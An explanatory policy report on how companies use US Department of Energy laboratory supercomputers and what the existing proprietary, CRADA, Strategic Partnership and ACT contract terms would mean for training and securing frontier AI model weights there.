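# Proprietary and Classified Computing for Companies at US Department of Energy Laboratories, and What It Shows about Training Frontier AI There

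## The laboratories, their computers and the question of training AI there

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. They do research for the government in fields from particle physics to the maintenance of nuclear weapons, and several have supercomputers that are among the fastest in the world. Companies can use some of these machines, and can pay to keep most of their results confidential. Other machines hold classified information about nuclear weapons, and only people with a security clearance may use them.

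Some people who worry about the security of artificial intelligence (AI) want developers to train their most capable models at DOE sites, because they think a place able to guard nuclear secrets could guard an AI model too. There are several quite different plans for doing this, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Much of the information needed to judge them is about the laboratories rather than AI: who runs them, who may use their computers and on what terms, and how well they have kept secrets so far.

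### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The government owns the laboratories but, with one exception, does not run them. This arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) traces it to the government's wish to control the production of fissionable material but also keep using university scientists and industry engineers. The solution was the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, where the government owns the site and a company, university or consortium employs the staff and manages the work under a long contract. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which a 2020 list from the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021), classifies as government-owned and government-operated.

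The other 16 belong to a legal class called federally funded research and development centres. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), written for the US Congress, explains that their contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring, which helps them recruit scientists. A centre may also see government and supplier data, including proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must act independently, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

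The rule on conflicts of interest could matter for AI if a laboratory hosted one developer's training run while testing its rivals' models for dangerous capabilities. DOE laboratories already do such testing, and the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* presents the test machines as a neutral platform for it.

Six laboratories matter most for the question of training AI. The contractor and spending data below come from Gallo. The spending covers all federally funded research at each site, not only computing.

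| Laboratory | Responsible part of DOE | Laboratory contractor | Federally funded R&D, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle, LLC | $2.09 billion |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne, LLC | $1.08 billion |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | $1.14 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | $2.19 billion |
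| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security, LLC | $3.92 billion |
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC | $4.58 billion |

The contractors do not run the laboratories for large profits. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, fees average less than 3.5 per cent of annual operating costs across the department's contractor-run laboratories, and less than 1 per cent at those under the Office of Science. DOE's leverage over a contractor is mainly the contract itself. Officials appraise each Office of Science contractor every year, and a good appraisal can extend the contract. A contractor with a bad record can lose the site. In 2018, as Gallo recounts, DOE gave Los Alamos to a new contractor after concerns about the old one's performance, including health and safety. Reporters pointed out at the time that the University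 of California belonged to both the old and new management teams.

A company with a job to run signs with the contractor, uses a government-owned machine, and follows DOE's rules. The people who administer Frontier, the large supercomputer at Oak Ridge, are UT-Battelle employees, not civil servants.

### Open centres and weapons laboratories

The table's second column lists two parts of the department with very different purposes. The Office of Science funds most of DOE's basic research. Congress gave it $8.24 billion for fiscal year 2024, including about $1 billion for computing research and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Its laboratories host user facilities, which are research installations open to outsiders, including scientists funded by private firms. The department's general legal powers also include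 doing research for others who reimburse the cost, according to the same overview.

Three of the user facilities are supercomputer centres. Oak Ridge has Frontier and Argonne has Aurora. Berkeley's centre serves about 8,000 researchers a year, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE High-End Computing* (2026), a secondary guide to the legislation. Most users pay nothing. They compete for computer time by submitting proposals, and they publish their findings.

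The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, uses its computers to help check that ageing warheads would still work and would not go off by accident. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and since 1995 it has relied on a programme of experiments and simulation for these checks. The largest machine in that programme is El Capitan at Livermore. NNSA's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024) gives its measured speed as 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 quintillion calculations a second, which made it the fastest supercomputer in the world in the ranking published that November. Its users are weapons scientists from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. They cannot publish much of what they calculate because it is Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and nuclear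 materials.

Whether computing is open or classified depends on the machine, not on whether the laboratory specializes in weapons or science. Livermore set aside Tuolumne, a smaller companion to El Capitan, for unclassified science. Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) reported that El Capitan itself spent its first months in testing and was due to be fully deployed as a classified machine in March 2025. According to the department's page on testbeds, DOE runs separate systems for open science, for "controlled unclassified information" (material that is sensitive but not secret in law) and for classified data. So knowing that a company has worked "at Livermore" is not enough to tell which computer it used or what security surrounded it.

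### Three kinds of work

Reports that a company "uses a DOE supercomputer" can refer to any of three activities.

One way for a company to use the laboratories' computers is through open research. A scientist who works for the company applies for computer time in the same competition as university scientists, pays nothing if the proposal succeeds, and is expected to publish. The company gains knowledge and perhaps reputation, but little secrecy.

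Another is confidential work under a proprietary user agreement. The company pays the full cost, keeps most of its results to itself, and runs its job on an unclassified machine. The secret belongs to the company, and a contract and the computer centre's ordinary security protect it.

Classified work for the government differs from proprietary work in nearly every respect. The government owns the information, criminal law protects it, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Companies usually take part as suppliers, which is different from using the computers for their own products. For example, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chip designer AMD worked with the laboratories to build El Capitan, a government weapons computer.

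The word "confidential" can be confusing here because "Confidential" is also the lowest level of classified information in the American system. A car maker's confidential simulation is not classified, because it contains no state secret, and it stays unclassified however much the company pays. The same is true of an AI model that a company trains for commercial sale, however valuable the model is.

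### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the unfinished model on a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with many more batches. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its day. It occupies a huge number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results so that they work as a single machine.

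Inference comes after training. The department's testbed page defines it as "the process of running prompts against an AI model". Somebody types a question, and the computer calculates an answer from the finished weights without changing them.

Running a finished model and training a new one both put the weights on the laboratory's machine, where they could be stolen. One copy of a finished model needs only a small part of a large supercomputer, and the developer can deliver it without sending its training data, training code or research staff. A frontier training run needs all of these, as well as an enormous machine that other users are not waiting to use. Running a company's model successfully therefore shows rather little about whether a laboratory could train one.

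Developers and governments fear the theft of weights in particular because weights are very expensive to produce and very easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. He can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the copy, and the owner may not notice the loss because the original stays where it was. For a developer, this is a serious commercial loss. Governments also worry that a rival state or criminal group will acquire abilities in hacking or weapons design that it could not have built for itself. A thief still needs many chips to run a large model, and a stolen model goes out of date, but these limits are less reassuring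 when the thief is a state, which can buy chips and steal again.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE already has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to combine the department's supercomputers, its scientific data and outside cloud computing into one platform for AI in science. The platform's computers must be able to support "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference". The order also provides for partnerships with companies, with security rules and vetting for outside participants.

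The models that the order describes are scientific ones, trained largely on federal research data, and the company partnerships exist to support the Genesis Mission. Nothing in the order offers the laboratories' machines to a developer for its own commercial model. The platform's first demonstration, in the summer of 2026, showed inference, the use of finished models. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, users pick a model from a menu, generate a key and start work. Companies' contributions also suggest a focus on using models rather than training them. About a year into the programme, companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of a model) and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Classified AI work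 within the Mission falls to NNSA, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). Oak Ridge contributes two new machines, Lux and Discovery.

Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. The text of the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, for now uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term, so a DOE announcement about "SI" does not necessarily concern more capable systems than those previously called AI. Agencies do not have to rewrite older documents, and the Genesis order keeps its original wording.

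### What "training at a national laboratory" can mean

Suppose now that someone proposes to train a frontier model "at a national laboratory". There are at least three things this could mean.

(a) **Buying time on a laboratory's machine.** The developer pays to run its training job on a government-owned, unclassified supercomputer such as Frontier. The laboratory contractor operates the machine, and other users are also entitled to time on it. Apart from its size, the job would resemble the confidential work that companies already pay for.

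(b) **A private data centre on DOE land.** The developer, or a firm that builds for it, installs its own computers on a site DOE owns. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions that DOE has announced plans to work with private companies on AI data centres and power plants on its land. The government provides the land, and whether it also provides security depends on the terms.

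(c) **Training inside a classified facility.** The developer trains its model on the government's classified computers and networks, among cleared staff. NNSA already plans some training of this general sort. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists AI assistants trained on classified data among the intended uses of El Capitan. Those assistants would be tools for the government's own scientists. Companies' finished models have also been installed for inference on Venado, a computer at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory. Training a company's next commercial model in such a facility would differ from both cases, and the company would eventually want to take the weights out and sell access to them.

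Advocates of training AI at the laboratories can cite real precedents, but these involve different machines, with different rules and owners, and do not describe one place with all the advantages. Companies have bought confidential computer time from DOE, the department is opening its land to data centres, and the weapons laboratories have guarded secrets for eighty years, with some well-known lapses.

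Evidence about one arrangement may not apply to another. The open questions are whether a company's experience with paid time on Frontier is evidence about what would happen in a classified facility, whether the security of a nuclear site extends to a private building inside its fence, and how much being able to run a finished model in secret shows about a laboratory's ability to train one.

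## What a company signs to buy confidential computing time

DOE wrote one standard form of the proprietary user agreement for all its facilities, and each laboratory adapts it. The most relevant version here is the *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), a template from the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), the supercomputer centre at Berkeley. There seems to be no later public version.

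The standard form is an attachment to the Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*. DOE did not write it with AI in mind, or even mainly for computers. Its minimum charge is one eight-hour shift, which makes sense for a laboratory instrument, and its examples of trade secrets include chemical compositions and manufacturing methods. An AI developer would have to fit its work into this language.

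### Approval, price and a place in the queue

The company first submits a proposal. The director of the centre or DOE decides whether to accept it, and the company cannot appeal. The project's title and scope are public, so the company has to describe the work without revealing secrets. This is easy for most companies. A car maker can write "simulation of airflow" without helping its competitors, and an AI developer could probably write "training a language model".

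Berkeley also requires the company and the laboratory to agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data that will become public, even though the company is paying the full cost. DOE's patent waiver for paying users asks only for a report that describes the work without revealing secrets. DOE does ask for a list when the government subsidises the computer time, so Berkeley may have copied the clause from its agreement for subsidised users. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2010) instead requires the company to provide a project description that the laboratory can publish and, if the laboratory asks, a final report that it can also publish.

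The price follows DOE's rule of full cost recovery. The templates cite an old version of the pricing order, Order O 522.1. The current version, the Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), took effect in August 2026. It defines full cost as the direct cost of the work and a share of overheads, plus a federal administrative charge of 1 per cent of their sum. Small American businesses don't pay this charge.

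The "full cost" a company pays covers things like staff, electricity and upkeep, but apparently very little of what the government spent to buy the machine. The 1 per cent has to cover federal overheads, depreciation and interest on the government's capital, and a laboratory may not charge for depreciation separately. The owner of a private data centre could not price its computers this way for long, so the pricing rule is one of the arrangement's attractions for a developer. However, DOE's older pricing regulation, as published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), still lists depreciation as a cost, so the two texts don't quite match.

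The company pays in advance, in dollars, and none of the money may come from the federal government. At Berkeley, it pays either the whole estimate at once or monthly instalments plus a deposit that covers roughly the last four months of work. If the deposit runs short, the laboratory can stop work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2019), which Los Alamos and Sandia use for a shared nanotechnology centre, instead requires a company paying in instalments to keep a reserve worth 60 days of work and pay at least 30 days ahead. The rest of the 2019 text is nearly the same as DOE's original form.

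The laboratory has "sole responsibility and discretion" over scheduling, so paying does not guarantee a company a fixed place in the queue. Oak Ridge also disclaims responsibility for failing to provide the facility at any particular time, whatever the cause. Many simulations can wait a week, but a frontier training run needs all its chips at once for a long time, and the contract guarantees neither a start date nor uninterrupted use. Either side may also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, in which case the company pays the costs so far and the costs of stopping. A company could therefore lose access to the machine partway through a long training run without either side breaching the contract.

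### Who protects the data and who may look at it

Under the Berkeley template, the company is "solely responsible" for the security of its data on the laboratory's systems. It must examine the centre's protections, such as passwords, file permissions and network security, and store only data it thinks they protect well enough. ALCF, the Argonne computing centre that runs Aurora, similarly leaves users to provide whatever security they need. Its *Data Policy* describes an open research network on which the centre cannot guarantee complete security and does not encrypt stored data.

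If the company properly marks its data as proprietary, the laboratory and the government promise not to disclose it to anyone outside "the Government and CONTRACTOR". "The Government" means the United States government, not just DOE, and the contractor at Berkeley is the University of California. The promise would prohibit an official from giving a model to a competitor, but it would not prevent one federal agency from passing it to another.

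DOE and the laboratory may also inspect all code, files and data on the Berkeley machines without notifying the company. The stated purpose is to check that users obey the security rules and the law, but the right to inspect is "unrestricted". Oak Ridge puts the equivalent in its computer rules instead of the contract. The *Computing Policy* of OLCF, the centre that runs Frontier, says that users have no expectation of privacy and that the laboratory can open any file without telling them. Other facilities operate with less access to users' data. At the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience facility also at Berkeley, staff do not generate or review a paying user's data.

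Berkeley forbids putting classified information on its computers or using them to design nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. Export-controlled software, health records and personally identifiable information require written permission, which the laboratory can refuse. Oak Ridge bars personal information from its systems altogether.

These terms are not a problem for an ordinary engineering firm, but the rule on personal information is a serious one for an AI developer, because language models learn from vast amounts of web text full of names, addresses and details of people's lives. The ban on weapons design could also matter, because developers test their models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, and a test that asks a model to plan a weapon somewhat resembles what the contract forbids. A developer would want written permission for both the training data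 and the tests before uploading anything.

It is also unclear whether Berkeley sells confidential computing at all. NERSC's usage policy, as of November 2024, describes an open research centre where users may not produce proprietary results. Under the template's security article, the stricter of the contract and the centre's policies applies, so an agreement for proprietary work could be read as forbidding that work. Another article gives the contract priority over other documents that either side issues for the project, which could support the opposite reading. Oak Ridge's position is clearer, because OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) expressly include proprietary research among the approved uses of its computers.

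The company bears most of the loss if something goes wrong. The laboratory gives no warranty on the facility and accepts no liability for consequential damages, such as sales lost because of a failure. The company must cover the government and the laboratory against claims over products it makes from the work. It must also cover them against other claims of injury or damage arising from the project, unless those claims result directly from the government's or laboratory's fault. DOE explains in the waiver that it asks more of paying users here because their work does not advance its research mission.

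### Inventions and the class waivers

The Atomic Energy Act and a 1974 act on non-nuclear energy research give DOE title to inventions made under almost any research arrangement with it, including work in its facilities, even when the inventor receives no government money. DOE can waive this right, and a class waiver does so in advance for everyone in a given category.

Under waiver W(C)2008-005, a paying company can own whatever it invents if it reports the invention to DOE within six months and then claims title. The government gets no "march-in rights" (the power to make a patent owner license others), and its only licence is for anything the company builds into the facility and leaves there. The waiver applies only where the company does the research alone. Laboratory staff may operate the equipment, but if they join in the research, the company needs a different agreement.

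The Department of Energy (DOE) justifies this generous waiver by saying that, in its experience, paying users don't make new inventions at the facility. They use the equipment to examine a material or to confirm research they have already done at their own facilities. A company training a frontier model would instead create its main product on the government's machine. The waiver would still apply as written, but the argument for it would be weaker, and DOE might want to reconsider the waiver if the product were worth billions.

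Supercomputers also have their own waivers. Many small firms could not afford the full cost, so DOE began to let companies do proprietary work without paying it. In 2007 it did this for industrial users of INCITE, a competition for very large scientific projects. Oak Ridge got permission in 2009 for a one-year pilot with at most three projects, and DOE removed both limits in 2011. By fiscal year 2014, nine projects were using the Oak Ridge arrangement.

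The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users*, W(C)2014-005, extended the idea to a third route, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). This programme could allocate up to 30 per cent of the computing at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, and favours risky simulations related to DOE's energy mission. A company that wins time can keep its inventions and most of its data, but must agree on a list of results to release. The waiver is mainly for firms under American control, although DOE can admit others case by case. Berkeley has a separate contract for the programme, NERSC's second *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), under which the government covers some or all of the cost. Its data and security terms are almost identical to those for companies that pay.

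An AI developer could apply, but it would compete in peer review with energy and climate projects. This route would suit a specialised model for materials research much better than a general commercial one.

### The free agreement

Users doing open research sign a non-proprietary agreement, under which they get free computer time in return for openness. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *User Agreements* reserves this agreement for research that the user intends to publish and that advances the user's field rather than a commercial product.

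NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) gives the government unlimited rights in the technical data that the project produces or specifically uses, except for commercial software that the user has licensed from others. The government may therefore use, copy or publish the data for any purpose and let others do the same. The user may not mark new data as proprietary. The user can own its inventions, subject to a free licence for the government, march-in rights and a preference for manufacture in the United States.

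The laboratories differ in how they treat proprietary material that users bring with them. Oak Ridge lets users work with proprietary data or software as long as all the output is open. At Berkeley, users bring proprietary data at their own risk, and the laboratory treats it like any other technical data, regardless of how they have marked it. A developer that ran its secret model at Berkeley under the free agreement, even just for inference, could give the government unlimited rights in the weights.

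| | Paid agreement | Subsidised agreement (ALCC) | Free agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for computer time | The company, in advance | The government, in whole or part | The government |
| What the company must release | A general report; at Berkeley also a list of results | A general report and a list of results | The results of the research |
| Government rights in inventions | Only in what stays built into the facility | Only in what stays built into the facility | Licence, march-in rights, preference for US industry |
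| Government rights in new data | None, if the company marks the data and removes it in time | None, on the same conditions | Unlimited |

### Are model weights "proprietary data"?

The protections in the paid agreement depend on two definitions. One is of "technical data", which means recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature", in any form. A model's weights are the recorded product of a technical process, so it is hard to see how this definition could exclude them.

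"Proprietary data" is narrower. It covers only technical data that embodies trade secrets, was developed at private expense, and is marked "Proprietary Data". The owner must not have released it or given it to anyone, including the government, without a duty of confidentiality.

The weights of an unreleased commercial model should meet most of these conditions. Selling access over the internet does not change this, because customers receive the model's answers and not its weights. A model whose weights anyone can download would not qualify. None of the definition's examples resembles a model, but they are introduced with "such as", so others are possible. Oak Ridge's version includes "software" among its examples, which is closer to model weights.

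Training is clearly done at private expense when the developer pays full cost. This is less clear under the ALCC waiver, because public money pays for some of the training. The waiver is clearly meant to let the company own the resulting data, but a developer with a valuable model would want the contract to cover the weights explicitly.

A note to DOE's standard form, repeated in the 2019 Los Alamos version, poses a greater risk. It lets a laboratory choose an agreement that denies proprietary status to data "first produced" at the facility, unless the data embodies secrets the user already had. A model trained from scratch at the facility is first produced there, so the developer would have to argue that the weights embody its secret training data and methods. That argument is plausible, but I know of no ruling that settles it.

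Berkeley's template does not contain this note, and DOE has to approve a laboratory's reasons for using the option.

Marking data as proprietary is another difficulty. At Berkeley, the company has to put a legend on the cover page of each document and identify every page to which it applies. A file of a trillion numbers has no cover page. A developer could put the legend in the file's name or header, and a reasonable official would probably accept that, but the contract doesn't provide for it. Oak Ridge handles this better by setting up a "USER Proprietary Directory" and treating everything the company stores there as proprietary.

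### One model, from upload to deletion

Suppose a developer with a partly trained model signs the Berkeley template to buy computing time to finish training it. Oak Ridge's more detailed rules show what handling the files involves in practice.

The developer first sends its weights, code and training data over the network. If it encrypts the transfer, only its own staff should be able to read them at this point. Oak Ridge supplies encrypted tools and tells users to use them for sensitive data. At Argonne, one standard transfer tool doesn't encrypt the data itself unless the user chooses that option. The developer is responsible for its data in transit and in storage, so it would bear the loss if someone intercepted the transfer. A careless employee could also put the files in the wrong place. Oak Ridge bans sensitive data from home directories, which are accessible from every system on the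 centre's network.

Once training starts, many more people could gain access to the weights. Other projects may run on the machine at the same time, and Oak Ridge warns that those projects' users may include foreign nationals, although the system restricts each user to their own part. A developer can reserve the machine for itself, but the centre then deducts the use of the whole system from the developer's allocation. Laboratory employees and authorised vendor staff who have "root" (administrator) privileges can read everything and even log in as another user. Under OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), subcontractors' employees who help with a project may also see proprietary information unless the project's leader objects, but they must keep it confidential.

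If one of these people leaked the weights, the laboratory might have broken its promise not to disclose them, and the developer could sue. But the exclusion of consequential damages may well prevent the developer from recovering most of the stolen model's value. If an outsider broke in, the laboratory could cite the clause that makes the developer solely responsible for security. Oak Ridge's policy also disclaims liability for lost or corrupted data, even if the cause is negligence or malicious action.

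A long training run also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that allow the run to restart after a failure. Each checkpoint contains all the weights, so there are soon dozens of copies that could be stolen. Some storage at Oak Ridge isn't backed up and automatically deletes files after 14 days without use, so a developer could lose a checkpoint it needed. At Berkeley, copies may instead last longer than the developer wants, because the centre may back up files automatically and keep the backups until it deletes or overwrites them. The developer can ask Berkeley not to back up its files, and should do so before the first upload.

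After downloading the finished model's weights, the developer must delete the copies left on the laboratory's machine. At Berkeley it must do this by the time the agreement ends. At Oak Ridge it has 30 days after the project ends and must use an approved program that overwrites the files. Secure deletion from Oak Ridge's tape archive is impossible, according to OLCF, which tells users not to keep sensitive data there for long. OLCF locks up the tapes and erases them magnetically when it takes them out of service.

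If a company fails to remove all its technical data, the government gains unlimited rights in whatever remains, including proprietary data. A forgotten checkpoint could give the government the right to use the model, publish it or give it to a competitor. Berkeley's contract has an exception for backups, but the clause cites the wrong article of the contract, which a careful lawyer would want to correct.

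An abrupt ending would be worse, because the developer must remove its data "by or before termination". If Berkeley decides that a user has broken its policies, it can terminate the agreement immediately, which would leave the developer no time to do so. The text permits DOE to claim a company's model in this way, though it seems unlikely that DOE would, and a court might not allow it. A developer with a model worth billions would still not want to depend on the government's restraint.

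After the files are gone, the developer still has to deliver its public report. If the finished model later injures someone and the victim sues the laboratory, the developer has to cover the claim.

### Which terms a company can change

DOE marks the most important clauses of the form with three asterisks. A DOE contracting officer, the official with authority over the department's contracts, must approve any change to these clauses and any substantive change to the others. The laboratory can make only minor changes to the unmarked clauses on its own. DOE warns on the form, in capital letters, that asking for approval will probably delay access.

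In the Berkeley template, the unmarked clauses cover the scope of the work, the length of the agreement, payment and admission to the site. A company can settle the dates and payment schedule with the laboratory, and the two sides must agree on which results to release. The company can also arrange for the centre not to make backups and, at Oak Ridge, exclude particular subcontractors. It can't negotiate the pricing rule, because only DOE's chief financial officer or the Secretary of Energy can grant exceptions.

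A frontier developer would probably also want a guaranteed block of time, longer notice, a chance to remove its files after a sudden termination, limits on inspection and some compensation if the laboratory's mistake led to a theft. These requests all fall under clauses marked with asterisks. DOE could agree to them, and the form does vary. For example, Berkeley's version has a long article on cyber security in place of the standard text's single sentence about export controls. But a contract with all these changes would have little in common with the one that companies sign today. For companies that need more than the contracting officer will approve, DOE's form suggests two more flexible agreements, a CRADA (a joint research agreement) or a Strategic Partnership Project (work that the laboratory does for a paying sponsor).

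## Joint research agreements and work paid for by companies

A company that only needs a laboratory's machine can use a proprietary user agreement, but one that also wants the laboratory's scientists to work on its problem must sign a different contract. IBM's *CRADA, WFO, PUA and NPUA Comparison Table, with suggested changes*, which the company submitted to DOE, sorts the options by who pays and who does the work. If the company pays and uses laboratory staff only incidentally, it needs the proprietary user agreement. If it hires the staff to do work for it, it needs a Strategic Partnership Project, which DOE then called Work for Others. If it does research jointly with them, it needs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

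There is also a newer contract, the Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), which the laboratory contractor signs at its own risk.

### CRADAs

A CRADA is legally separate from government purchasing. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory can contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but it can't give the partner money. The partner can contribute any of these, as well as money. The research must fit the laboratory's mission.

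The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), an order last amended in October 2024, contains the department's rules and model contract for these agreements (CRADAs). A company may pay the whole cost of a CRADA, but it must also collaborate by doing some of the research, so a developer that wanted only processors and guards would fit badly. DOE lets its field offices change the standard terms in unusual cases, such as a project without much human collaboration, so a training run is not ruled out.

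Each side can own the inventions its employees make. The company gets the option of an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions, for reasonable compensation and in a field of use that the two sides agree on beforehand. The government keeps a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use every invention from the project, or to have someone else use it on the government's behalf.

The government also keeps march-in rights, but the U.S. Code limits them to exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the company isn't meeting. For a few years, NNSA officials could waive the government's licence if keeping the licence would hold an important national security invention off the market. Congress let that power expire in 2005.

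For an AI developer, the rules on data matter more than those on inventions, because a model's weights are data. The model CRADA distinguishes information a company developed outside the project at its own expense from information the project produces. A finished AI model that the company brings to the project belongs to the first group. If the company marks it as proprietary, the laboratory must keep it confidential for the number of years the parties set in the contract.

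A model trained during the project is "Generated Information", and the government has unlimited rights in it unless one of the parties marks it as protected. DOE's template contract limits that protection to five years after the information is produced. During that time, DOE can still have the information sent to its other facilities for government use, under the same protection. For up to two years after the final report, DOE can also request technical information from the project, which could well include the model's weights.

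In 2021, Congress let agencies extend the five-year limit to as much as 30 years if the nature of the information, "including nuclear technology", could reasonably require that long to reach the market. DOE's order and model contract still use five years. A developer could ask for longer but would struggle to meet the legal test, since a commercial AI model goes on sale soon after training.

Five years may be enough to protect the commercial value of the weights themselves, because developers replace their leading models much faster than that. It is less satisfactory for security, because an old model could still be misused or reveal how its developer trains newer ones. After five years, this law's exemption from freedom-of-information requests ends, and the government would be free to publish the model or give it to others.

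The software terms in DOE's model CRADA also show how little DOE had AI companies in mind. The parties agree that they will create no computer software, and they must amend the contract if this changes. DOE has alternative wording for software projects, but the parties would still have to decide whether an AI model's weights are software, data or both.

The other clause requires products that embody intellectual property from the project to be "substantially manufactured in the United States". A company may introduce a new process or service abroad only if it has already introduced it at its American manufacturing facilities, or does so at the same time. The contract's definition of intellectual property includes protected project data, so the clause would cover weights that the developer had marked. It's unclear how the clause would apply in practice, because data centres aren't obviously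 "manufacturing facilities", but a developer that trained a model in Tennessee and served it from data centres in both America and Europe would probably comply.

### Strategic Partnership Projects

In a Strategic Partnership Project, the company is a customer and pays the full cost in advance. The Department of Energy order *Strategic Partnership Projects* (2018) sets the rules and has its own standard contract terms.

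The company gets better terms here than under a CRADA. It can normally own even inventions made by laboratory staff, subject to the same kind of government licence. In rare cases, DOE will limit that licence to research, but it then wants more access to the project's data and limits the data's protection to five years. DOE doesn't offer this for national security work. The manufacturing condition is also narrower than under a CRADA. The company can't give anyone the exclusive right to use or sell an invention in the United States unless the products will be substantially made there, and DOE can waive this condition.

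The company can mark the project's results as proprietary if they contain trade secrets. The laboratory may then use the marked data only to do the work, and must dispose of them at the end as the company requests. The company is responsible for removing the data from the site. The promise not to disclose them has no end date, so this contract suits a secret model much better than a CRADA does. The government may inspect the data for up to three years after the project to check that the company marked them correctly. The company can't keep its own name secret, and it must supply a description of the work that DOE can publish.

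A developer could also use this contract to buy extra security. If a customer needs more protection than DOE's own work receives, the standard terms allow the laboratory to provide it and charge the customer. The developer could pay for additional guards, staff vetting or a separate network if the laboratory agreed. It could also pay for equipment, which it would own after the agreement ended unless the parties decided otherwise. DOE, however, owns any permanent construction that a customer funds, and projects above a certain size need approval from senior officials.

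The greatest obstacle is a rule against competing with private business. DOE's policy is to offer its resources to outsiders "when private facilities are inadequate". Before any project starts, a DOE official must certify that it fits the laboratory's mission, won't harm DOE's programmes or burden its resources in future, and won't put the laboratory in direct competition with the domestic private sector. Cloud companies rent out AI chips in large numbers, so they could reasonably object if a laboratory trained a commercial model for a customer.

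An advocate of training at the laboratories could answer that the developer is buying security against foreign states, which cloud companies can't provide. This is a good argument if the laboratory offers better security than the cloud, but it wouldn't help a developer that got only the ordinary protection of an unclassified machine. The rule doesn't apply to a company whose own staff do the work at a user facility, because DOE excludes such work from the order. A developer could therefore buy time on Frontier without passing this test, but would have to pass it if it asked laboratory staff to run the project.

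### Agreements for Commercializing Technology

DOE introduced ACT because companies had complained about the existing contracts. *Department of Energy Agreements for Commercializing Technology* (Howieson, Sergi and Shipp, 2013) describes it as a three-year pilot that DOE announced in December 2011. Eight laboratories took part. The announcement, *Eight national labs offer streamlined partnership agreements*, promised more freedom to negotiate intellectual property than under a CRADA or Work for Others. ACT continued after the pilot, and DOE issued the current version of its authorising clause, *Agreements for commercializing technology* (2024), in December 2024.

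The laboratory contractor makes the agreement in its own name. The government is not a party and accepts no obligations under it. The contractor uses government-owned equipment and must repay the full cost, but may charge the customer more in return for taking on risks or for other benefits. The contractor must first explain the cheaper alternatives, and the customer must certify that the contractor offered them.

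Under the standard CRADA and Strategic Partnership Project agreements, neither the government nor the contractor is liable for indirect losses such as lost sales. The disclaimer that DOE requires in an ACT agreement protects only the government. The contractor could therefore solve one of a developer's biggest problems by promising to compensate it if its weights were stolen, and could charge for that promise as an insurer would.

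But probably no contractor would do this for a frontier model, because the loss of one model could cost far more than the small fees contractors earn in a year. If the contractor is a company set up only to run a laboratory, its promise may also be worth little unless its parent organisations or an outside insurer guarantees it.

The contractor also can't guarantee access to the machine. DOE can order the contractor to stop work that interferes with the department's own projects, or any work when stopping is in the government's best interest. The contracting officer can withdraw equipment from ACT work at any time by written notice. The contractor bears the resulting costs, which would make the contractor reluctant to promise a developer several uninterrupted months on a large machine. ACT work gets no higher priority than a Strategic Partnership Project and is subject to the same rule against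 competing with private firms.

The table compares the standard terms. The ACT terms depend partly on a separate patent waiver, W(C)-2011-013, and on what the contractor and customer negotiate.

| | CRADA | Strategic Partnership Project | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, DOE or both | The company, in advance, at full cost | The company, at full cost or more |
| Who does the work | The laboratory and the company | Mainly the laboratory | Mainly the laboratory |
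| Who can own inventions | Each side owns its own; the company can license the laboratory's | Normally the company, including inventions by laboratory staff | Negotiable under the waiver |
| How long new data stay protected | Up to 5 years in DOE's model; the law allows up to 30 | No end date for marked data | Negotiable under the waiver |
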